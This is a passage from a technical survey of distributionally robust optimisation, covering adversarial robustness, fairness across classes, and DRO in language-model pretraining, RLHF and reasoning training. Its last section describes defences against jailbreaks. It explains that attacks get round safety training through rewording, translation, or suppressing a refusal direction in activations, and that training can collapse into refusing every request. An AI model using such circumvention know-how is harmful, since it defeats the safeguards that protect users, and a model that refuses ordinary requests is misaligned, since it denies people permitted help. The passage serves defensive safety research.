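| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |

The ordinary network got every attacked image wrong in all four classes. Adversarial training reduced the error under attack by 65.7 points for cars but only 17.3 for cats, and it increased the error on unaltered images most for cats.

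Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen even with the best possible linear classifier. They consider two classes with normally distributed features, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. An attack moves every example towards the other class, so the best robust classifier is the one that would be best if the two centres were closer together. As the centres approach each other, the best boundary shifts towards the harder class.

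In one dimension, let the easy class have mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The boundary with the lowest average error is at −0.34, where the error rates are 4.8 and 12.1 per cent. A perturbation budget of 1 in effect moves the means to −1 and 1, and the boundary with the lowest average error under perturbation is at 0.24. There, the error rates on unaltered inputs are 1.3 and 18.9 per cent. The average error on these inputs rises by 1.6 points, while the gap between the classes more than doubles.

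In the ten examples, too, the attack widens the gap between the groups. Adversarial training minimises the average attacked loss, with groups weighted by their training proportions, so it will raise the loss in one group if that lowers the losses in the others by more in total.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports similar gaps across datasets, network designs and training schedules. It attributes them partly to classes that share features and are easily confused. Adjusting the class weights during training narrowed the gaps but lowered overall accuracy or robustness. If cats and dogs really are harder to tell apart under attack, no amount of extra weight would close the gap completely, just as it would not for a group with noisy labels.

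### Theories that include both adversaries

Blanchet and colleagues bring reweighting and movement into one transport problem by giving each example a second coordinate, its weight $w$. The reference distribution puts every example at $w=1$, and the adversary may transport it to a new input $z$ and a new weight. One possible cost is

$$\gamma_1\,w\,\|z-z_i\|+\gamma_2\,(w-1)^2,$$

with a separate price for moving inputs and for changing weights. An infinite $\gamma_1$ leaves only reweighting and gives a chi-square ball. An infinite $\gamma_2$ leaves only movement and gives an order-1 Wasserstein ball. With finite prices, the adversary divides one budget between the two.

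The weights must also satisfy moment constraints. Requiring the average weight over the whole dataset to equal 1 allows probability to shift from one example to another. Requiring an average of 1 separately for each of the $n$ training examples fixes each example's total weight, though the adversary may still split that weight unevenly between several inputs. The framework covers both kinds of shift, but the user must still work out which transport cost and constraints suit the intended shift.

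Birrell and Shen study a related construction called an optimal-transport-regularised divergence. It inserts an intermediate distribution $\nu$ between the reference $P$ and the shifted distribution $Q$:

$$D_f^c(Q\|P)=\inf_\nu\big\{D_f(\nu\|P)+W_c(\nu,Q)\big\}.$$

The adversary first reweights $P$ to get $\nu$ and then moves the inputs to get $Q$. The divergence and the transport cost both count towards the radius. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst case over a set of radius $r$ has the dual

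$$\inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma r+\gamma\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)/\gamma}\Big\},$$

where $\phi_\gamma$ is the penalised loss that Sinha and colleagues use. Training attacks each example and then gives exponentially more weight to those with a high penalised loss.

In the ten examples, suppose that an attack can move each input by up to 0.3 without penalty, but no farther. The losses after the attack are 0.5 for the correctly labelled examples in group A, 2.9 for the mislabelled one and 1.9 for those in group B. With exponential weighting at $\gamma=1$, each example in group B gets a weight of 1.55, up from 0.99 without the attack. The mislabelled example still has the largest weight, but it falls from 4.90 to 4.22 because the attack raises its loss by less than it raises the losses in group B.

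Birrell and Shen prove that the lowest worst-case risk computed from a sample approaches the one for the true distribution. For transport sets alone, if the loss lies between 0 and $\beta$, the chance that it is too high by more than $2D_n+e$ is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2e^2n}{\beta^2}\Big),$$

and the same bound applies to its being too low. Here $D_n$ measures the complexity of the set of models. With $\beta=1$, $e=0.02$ and 10,000 examples, each chance is at most about 0.03 per cent. However, $D_n$ may be large for a neural network. The theorems also assume that the loss changes at a limited rate as the input moves.

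The results cover a fixed radius, as adversarial training requires, and costs that let an input leave its perturbation budget at a price. According to Birrell and Shen, earlier experiments found that such soft limits improved robustness to attack and that reweighting the attacked examples improved it further. For the combined sets, the theorem applies only to classification and its probability of failure includes the term

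$$\sum_y e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2},$$

where $p_y$ is the share of class $y$ and $p_0$ is a suitable constant. Rare classes make this term large. If a class has a share of 1 per cent and $p_0$ is 0.5 per cent, its contribution is about 0.61 with 10,000 examples and 0.007 with 100,000.

Chen and colleagues connect the reweighting sets through the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares distributions on different spaces. It uses only the distances within each space and looks for a coupling that preserves them. For two pairs drawn independently from the coupling $\pi$, the order-2 version is

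$$\mathrm{GW}(Q,P)^2=\inf_\pi\;\mathbb E\Big[\big(d(X,X')-d(Y,Y')\big)^2\Big],$$

where $X$ and $X'$ come from the first space and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the second. The authors' motivation is that useful data may come from a different setting, as when a social network stands in for an unknown network of disease contacts.

One can recover group DRO with a reference of $n$ equally likely abstract points, each at distance 1 from every other, by setting the distance between training examples to 1 within a group and 2 between groups. At radius zero, the adversary must choose $n$ equally weighted examples that are also all at distance 1 from each other, so they must come from the same group. If every group has $n$ examples, with $n$ at least 2, the adversary can only choose a whole group. The maximum loss over these distributions is the largest group loss, and adding mixtures of them would not change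 it.

If all the training examples are at distance 1 from one another, any $n$ of them qualify, and the problem becomes CVaR over the worst fraction $n/m$. Group labels therefore enter the problem through the distances, which rule out sets that mix examples from different groups. The group result does not cover the ten examples, whose groups have eight and two members.

The connection is more useful as an explanation than as a training method. Gromov-Wasserstein problems are NP-hard in general, and Chen and colleagues solve a relaxation that gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The relaxation's main matrix has $mn+1$ rows, which would be 268,521 for the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 56 reference points. Comparing the group losses directly takes one pass over the data.

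### Training for the worst group under attack

A hospital may see different patients and also use a different scanner. Separate guarantees against each change do not cover both together. In the ten examples, the worst-case risk is 1.0 when only the groups' proportions change and 1.02 when only the inputs move by up to 0.3. When both can change, the worst-case risk is 1.9, because the adversary can move the inputs and also put all the weight on group B.

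The matching training objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta,y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Group DRO's algorithm still applies, with PGD attacking each example before the weight and model updates. Without group labels, CVaR over the attacked losses gives an upper bound. For the worst 20 per cent of the ten examples, it is (2.9 + 1.9)/2 = 2.4.

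Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that reweighting is not enough for neural networks. One method they compare against is similar to group DRO and raises the weight of the class with the highest error under attack on the training data. Their own method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), measures each class's errors on held-out images and separates errors on unaltered images from errors that appear only under attack. It can increase a class's weights, its perturbation budget in training, or both. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

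| Training | Unaltered, average | Unaltered, worst class | Attacked, average | Attacked, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.5 | 33.8 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| Reweighting by training error | 19.2 | 28.3 | 58.2 | 80.1 |
| FRL, weights | 16.0 | 22.5 | 57.6 | 73.3 |
| FRL, budgets | 16.9 | 24.9 | 51.9 | 75.5 |
| FRL, weights and budgets | 17.0 | 26.8 | 52.7 | 69.5 |

Reweighting by training error helped the worst class on unaltered images but hardly improved it under attack, and it raised the average error in both cases. Xu and colleagues showed one reason in a further test. When they gave more weight to deer errors that appeared only under attack, those errors fell, but the model misclassified more unaltered deer. Enlarging the budget for deer reduced the errors under attack without increasing those on unaltered deer.

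The combined method lowered the error on attacked images by 13.2 points in the worst class and 3.7 points on average, but raised the average error on unaltered images by 1.5 points. The network still misclassified more than two thirds of attacked images in its worst class. The errors on attacked images come from PGD attacks, so the true worst-case errors may be higher.

According to a survey in *GF-Score* (2026), later methods also adapt the attack strength to each class or treat the problem as DRO over classes. Its examples of the DRO approach are FAAL (2024) and class-optimal distribution adversarial training (Zhi et al., 2025).

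The same combination can protect a group whose few training examples represent it poorly. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let the groups' proportions change freely and also let each group shift within its own infinity-Wasserstein ball:

$$\mathcal U=\Big\{\sum_g q_gQ_g:\;q\in\Delta_m,\;W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\varepsilon_g\Big\},\qquad \varepsilon_g=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

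Smaller groups get larger radii. In Waterbirds, the radius for the group of 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times the radius for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. Each radius limits the distance between the network's internal features just before its last layer, not between pixels. The algorithm moves these features by one projected gradient step, then updates the group weights and the model as in ordinary group DRO. It minimises an upper bound, because some of the altered features may not correspond to any image.

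The radius has the same $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ form as Sagawa and colleagues' group adjustment, which adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to a group's loss. If the loss rises by $s$ per unit of movement in the features, the new adversary adds $s\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the group's loss. The model can reduce this penalty by becoming less sensitive to its features, whereas the group adjustment is a constant that affects only the group weights.

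To test shifts within the smallest group, Jo and colleagues changed three datasets. In coloured MNIST, where colour is a spurious clue to the digit, they rotated the smallest group's test images by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and glasses in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

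| Dataset | Group DRO, usual version | Hierarchical set, usual version | Group DRO, shifted version | Hierarchical set, shifted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |

Group DRO and the hierarchical set score nearly the same on the usual versions of the datasets. The hierarchical set's largest gain is 12.3 points on the shifted CelebA, where average accuracy fell from 92.4 to 91.3 per cent. The coloured MNIST result is less certain, because group DRO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.2 points over three runs. Scores are higher on the shifted Waterbirds than on the usual version because the original dataset mislabels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With corrected labels and no shift, group DRO scores 94.1 and the hierarchical set 95.1.

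The gains on CelebA and Waterbirds show that assuming fixed group distributions can hurt performance even when the group labels are correct. The method still needs those labels, and it adds a radius to tune. Jo and colleagues tested rotations, new species and glasses but not pixel attacks, which can move a network's features much farther than the radius allows even when they change the image only slightly.

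## DRO in the training of language models

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its usual loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it using human judgements, problems whose answers a program can check, and examples of requests it should refuse. The groups in DRO can be kinds of text, people or problems, depending on the stage.

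### Choosing the mix of pretraining text

Adding unrelated text to the training data can make a model worse at its eventual task. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) compared a model trained only on restaurant reviews with one trained on 10 per cent reviews and 90 per cent news. On new reviews, the first model had a perplexity of 32 and the second had a perplexity of 43. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a value of 32 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 32 tokens.

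The topic CVaR method automatically sorts the sentences into ten topics and lets the adversary raise a topic's share to at most $1/\alpha$ times its training share. If the two groups in the ten examples were topics, $\alpha=0.5$ would let group B's share rise from 0.2 to 0.4, for a worst-case risk of 0.7. At $\alpha=0.2$, group B could have all the weight, and the worst-case risk would be 1.0, as in group DRO.

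Perplexity rose above 80 when the adversary could choose individual sentences instead of topics, because the worst sentences were often garbled and unlike any real test data. Oren and colleagues also subtracted an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss, an early form of excess loss. Without this correction, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews. When the model was trained on the mixture, using topics and this correction lowered perplexity on restaurant reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, and by about 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

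Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to choose the data for a large model, which they then train in the ordinary way. The groups are domains, such as web pages, books and computer code. The method has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mix of domains.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model.
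3. Average the domain weights over all the proxy's training steps.
4. Train the large model on text drawn from the domains in these proportions.

In the second step, the excess loss of domain $i$ in a batch with $T_i$ tokens from that domain is

$$\lambda_i=\frac1{T_i}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i}\max\big(\ell_{\theta,j}-\ell_{\text{ref},j},\,0\big),$$

where $\ell_{\theta,j}$ and $\ell_{\text{ref},j}$ are the losses of the proxy and the reference model on token $j$. The algorithm uses $\lambda_i$ in place of the loss in the usual group DRO update, then mixes in a small equal share for every domain.

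Suppose the proxy model's losses are 4.0 on emails and 2.8 on encyclopaedia articles, and the reference model's are 3.9 and 2.4. If the proxy's loss is higher than the reference model's on every token, the excess losses are 0.1 and 0.4, so DoReMi shifts weight towards the encyclopaedia articles even though their raw loss is lower.

The saddle-point result described earlier supports ordinary training on the averaged weights when the loss is convex. Language models have non-convex losses, and the large model is a different model from the proxy, so the result does not guarantee that this last step works.

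Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the data mix for one with 8 billion. On The Pile, a public collection with 22 domains, the larger model's average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mix. It reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000, and finding the weights took 8 per cent of the computation needed to train it. The share of general web text rose from 11 to 61 per cent, while that of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent. Perplexity still fell in every domain. Xie and colleagues suggest that models need few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, and that training on the text in between also helps with other domains.

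The gain was smaller on a second dataset with eight domains. One round of DoReMi was about as good as giving every domain equal weight. A second round, which used the first round's weights to train the reference model, produced weights that performed as well as those developers had tuned on the test tasks.

The mix improved as the proxy grew to 280 million parameters, but was worse with a proxy of 1 billion. With proxies of 70, 150 and 280 million parameters, the large model's log-perplexity in its worst domain was 1.63, 1.56 and 1.46, compared with 1.71 for the default mix. With the 1 billion parameter proxy, it was 1.58. That proxy was worse than an ordinarily trained model of its size in all 22 domains, and it favoured a different collection of web text. The chosen mix therefore depends on the proxy as well as the data. Xie and colleagues suspect that scaling the losses works less well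 than resampling the data, which would agree with the earlier comparisons of group DRO algorithms.

They also suggest using narrower domains, but warn that group DRO might then put all its weight on a few very hard examples. Diao and colleagues' Nemotron-CLIMB (2025) clusters the pretraining text and refines the mix over several rounds. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) compares DoReMi's weighting with a version that regularises the adversary. The regularised version had higher average accuracy at most checkpoints, by 0.04 to 0.96 percentage points. After 92.4 million tokens, it was slightly better on one set of science questions and slightly worse on another. This is weak evidence about full pretraining, which uses far more text.

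### When raters want different things

After pretraining, developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training raises the language model's expected reward. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers' rewards and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.

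A model trained on a single reward can almost always give the answer that most raters prefer, even when a sizeable minority disagrees. Suppose eight of ten raters always prefer a short answer and the other two always prefer a long one. The fitted rewards differ by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. Training also penalises the model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model, with strength $\beta$. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the best policy gives the short one with odds of $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1. At $\beta=1$ the odds are 4 to 1, but at $\beta=0.1$ they are about a million to 1, so the minority almost never gets the answer it prefers.

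Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse preferences with a single reward. They instead learn $K$ reward models with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating which reward model fits which preferences and refitting the models. The policy $\pi$ then maximises the lowest expected reward:

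$$\max_\pi\;\min_{k\le K}\;\mathbb E\big[r_k(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the model's answer. Suppose each rater in the example assigns a reward of 1 to the preferred answer and 0 to the other. If the model gives the short answer with probability $p$, the majority's expected reward is $p$ and the minority's is $1-p$, so the max-min policy is $p=0.5$. Compared with always giving the short answer, this policy raises the minority's reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the average over all ten raters from 0.8 to 0.5. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much priority the minority should have. Chakraborty and colleagues base their objective on an egalitarian principle and report that it worked well when preferences varied, both on GPT-2 and on a language model with 7 billion parameters.

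A simpler alternative optimises a fixed weighted sum of several rewards. *MPO* (2025) shows that minimising over these weights gives the max-min objective, so the fixed-weight and max-min approaches differ in the same way as importance weighting and group DRO.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply group DRO directly to the language model. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the DPO loss is

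$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right).$$

The DPO loss falls as the model, relative to the reference model, makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Their objective is $\min_\theta\max_gL_g(\theta)$, where $L_g$ is the average DPO loss on the comparisons from group $g$. They prove that building robustness into the reward or into the policy leads to the same objective.

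The prompt also includes the rater's group, for example as a short description. With this information, a model could give short answers to the majority and long ones to the minority, instead of the compromise in the example. Group DRO then mainly helps groups with little data or hard-to-learn preferences. The drawback is that the system needs each user's group as input when it answers.

The algorithm updates the group weights exponentially, as in ordinary group DRO, but draws comparisons in proportion to group size. To correct for this, it divides each loss and gradient by the group's share of the data. For a group with 1 per cent of the data, this multiplies them by 100, so a single comparison can change the group's weight considerably unless the step size is small.

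Ramesh, Hu and colleagues tested the method on opinion data from around the world. Compared with ordinary preference training, it significantly improved results for the worst groups and reduced differences in loss between groups. They acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and propose a compromise between the average and the worst case.

As with noisy class labels, group DRO may concentrate on a group whose members disagree with each other. The lowest possible expected DPO loss is 0.67 for a group whose raters split 60 to 40 on every comparison, and 0.20 for a group whose raters split 95 to 5.

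### Which preference shifts a ball covers

Preferences can also shift when no groups are known. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists differences between raters, biased selection of data and changes over time as causes. Several methods therefore minimise the worst-case DPO loss over a ball of distributions around the training comparisons.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) defines two robust versions of direct preference optimisation, KLDPO and WDPO. In both, the reference distribution is over comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice. KLDPO uses a Kullback-Leibler ball, so on a finite dataset it can only reweight existing comparisons. If the data contain only one comparison for a prompt, no reweighting can reverse the choice. WDPO uses a Wasserstein ball, which also allows new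 comparisons close to the existing ones, and reversed choices if the distance between opposite choices is finite.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) addresses changes in the prompts. It uses a total-variation ball, which lets the adversary move a limited share of the probability any distance.

*TPO* (2026) distinguishes changes in the proportions of groups, in the prompts within a group and in preferences for a given prompt. Its uncertainty set handles each kind of change separately, and it criticises earlier methods for lacking a single objective that covers all three.

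| Method | Uncertainty set | Main shift covered |
|---|---|---|
| Group robust preference optimisation | All mixtures of known groups | Different proportions of groups |
| Total-variation DPO | Total-variation ball | Different prompts |
| KLDPO | Kullback-Leibler ball over whole comparisons | Different weights on existing comparisons |
| WDPO | Wasserstein ball over whole comparisons | New comparisons near existing ones |
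| TPO | Separate sets for groups, prompts and preferences | All three shifts |

The chain rule for the Kullback-Leibler divergence supports using separate uncertainty sets for prompts and preferences. The divergence between two distributions of comparisons is the divergence between their prompts plus the average divergence between the answers and choices for a given prompt. If a single radius limits the total, the adversary can use all of it on either part. A developer who expects prompts to change a lot but preferences to stay stable would therefore have to allow large changes in preferences too.

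KLDPO may also change less than its objective suggests. Predicting which answer raters prefer is a classification problem with a logistic loss, so the theorem of Hu, Niu and colleagues on divergence balls applies to a model flexible enough to score every pair independently. Such a model would still favour the answer that most raters chose in the training data, though perhaps by a different margin. A Wasserstein ball depends on a distance between texts, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this transport cost may not match what people consider similar. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close in an embedding but mean opposite things.

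### Difficulty levels and tasks as groups

Developers train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is not a form of DRO. Its "group" consists of several answers to one prompt, and it compares each answer's reward with the average for that group. (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their preference method.)

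Suppose a model gives four answers to a problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If one answer is correct, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. GRPO then gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

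Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, add group DRO to this algorithm, using difficulty levels as the groups. For each prompt, they track how often the model gets at least one of eight answers right, and they sort the prompts into bins by this rate. A prompt changes bins as the model improves, but only after its rate crosses the boundary by a margin, so that chance variation does not keep moving it back and forth.

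Their first method, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a running average of the GRPO loss in each bin and multiplies the advantages by a weight that grows exponentially with that average. The second, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many answers the model generates for prompts in each bin, while keeping the average at four. More answers give a less noisy gradient, and in their simplified analysis the best number for a bin is proportional to the square root of its variance. For two equal-sized bins with variances of 1 and 9, the best allocation is two and six answers, which reduces the variance of the average gradient by a fifth compared with four answers each.

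The experiments used three sizes of the Qwen3 model, trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Averaged over all the test problems, the gains are 5 to 7 percentage points, which Panaganti and colleagues report as relative improvements of 9 to 13 per cent. They compared the best checkpoint of each run and did not test the two methods together. A smaller test of Prompt-GDRO did measure the worst group, where accuracy on a single attempt was 33.9 per cent with GRPO, 37.7 per cent with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6 per cent with Prompt-GDRO.

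Prompt-GDRO may not protect the prompts the model finds hardest. Its weights favoured bins where the model already succeeded fairly often, which Panaganti and colleagues describe as the frontier of what the model can learn. An adversary that used the failure rate would have chosen the bin with the lowest success rate. The groups also change as the model changes, so the guarantee for mixtures of fixed groups does not apply to the whole of training.

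Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, identify a likely reason. The GRPO loss can be zero both when every answer is right and when every answer is wrong, so it is a poor measure of which group is worst. They use tasks as groups and base the weights on the rewards themselves. With $J_k$ as the expected reward on task $k$, less a penalty for moving away from the reference model, their objective is

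$$\max_\theta\min_{z\in\Delta_K}\;\sum_{k=1}^K z_kJ_k(\theta)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{k=1}^K\Big|z_k-\frac1K\Big|.$$

The last term penalises unequal weights, like the penalties described earlier. Without it, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was worst at the time. In the practical algorithm, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues replace the penalty with a score that combines a task's reward with its recent improvement. Tasks with low scores gain weight, so a task that has stopped improving gets more weight than one with the same reward that is still improving.

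Prompts with zero advantages give no gradient, so they can also distort the weighting of tasks. Suppose two tasks have equal weight, but 80 per cent of the prompts in one and 20 per cent in the other have zero advantages. The first task then supplies only a fifth of the useful prompts. The algorithm corrects for this by drawing more prompts from that task until the useful ones match the intended proportions.

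On nine tasks (easy, medium and hard versions of number, logic and pattern puzzles), the method's worst-task accuracy was 46.3 per cent, 16 points higher than GRPO's and 6 points higher than that of DAPO, a variant that discards prompts with zero advantages. On a mix of mathematics, science questions and pattern puzzles, a larger model scored 12.6 points higher on its worst task with the method than with DAPO. It reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy of 25 per cent in about 5.5 hours instead of 13.3. Emphasising the worst task more lowered average accuracy, and the method does not cover tasks outside the training mix.

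In supervised fine-tuning, *STaR-DRO* (2026) also limits how much the group weights can change, and raises them only for groups with excess loss. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it lowered the validation loss in all nine main groups compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The average loss per group was 34.4 per cent lower than with standard group DRO, which also improved on ordinary fine-tuning at this size.

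*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) reweights parts of an answer instead of whole prompts. It uses an f-divergence set over the losses on successive spans of text, so training concentrates on the difficult steps of a solution. Adding DRO to the method raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems and 2.7 on a set of programming problems.

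### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get round it by rewording them. Adversarial training is harder for text than for images because an attacker has to replace whole tokens and can't change them slightly. Searching through possible replacements at every training step takes a lot of computation.

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead perturb the tokens' embeddings inside the model. These can change gradually, so gradient ascent can look for the worst perturbation, as it does for images. With $e(x_i)$ as the embeddings of a harmful request and $y_i$ as a safe response, the training objective has the general form

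$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(\theta;e(x_i)+\delta_i,y_i\big)+L_{\text{useful}}(\theta).$$

The second term is the ordinary loss on useful conversations. Without it, a model could lower the first term by refusing every request. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore good evidence of success only if the model also keeps answering ordinary questions. A second version of the method adapts a form of preference training and needs no separate data on useful conversations.

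Most perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any text, and a real attack may change many tokens and fall far outside the perturbation budget. The objective therefore gives no guarantee against real attacks. But Xhonneux and colleagues found that models trained to resist perturbed embeddings can also resist attacks made of ordinary text, and that computing the perturbations takes orders of magnitude less computation than searching through tokens.

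Other methods perturb the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses this approach against harmful behaviours that are hard to train away. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that different attacks work in a similar way, by suppressing a direction in the activations that is associated with refusal. Their method removes this direction during training, so that the model learns to refuse without depending on it. If $r$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the activations $h$ become

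$$h-(r^\top h)\,r.$$

Removing the refusal direction takes one calculation instead of a search, and Yu and colleagues show that it approximates the perturbation that most harms safety. They report that training this way made three models significantly more resistant to a wide range of attacks, with considerably less computation than earlier adversarial training. The approximation may fail for attacks that don't affect the refusal direction.

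Adversarially trained models can still fail when someone rephrases a request or translates it into another language. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training sets that cover too little of the range of possible requests. A translated request may be so far from every training example that it falls outside the small ball around each one. Their method uses a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually refining it, to produce a wider variety of likely prompts and responses, and then applies embedding perturbations to these as well. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods, but the added coverage depends on what the diffusion model can generate.

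*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) combines embedding perturbations with reweighting. Its method, WARDEN, attacks the training examples, then gives more weight to those with the highest losses, within an f-divergence ball. This focuses training on requests that the model still fails to refuse under attack, but it also makes labelling errors more harmful. If someone has labelled a harmless question as harmful, a model that answers it correctly has a high loss, and the extra weight pushes the model towards refusing similar questions.
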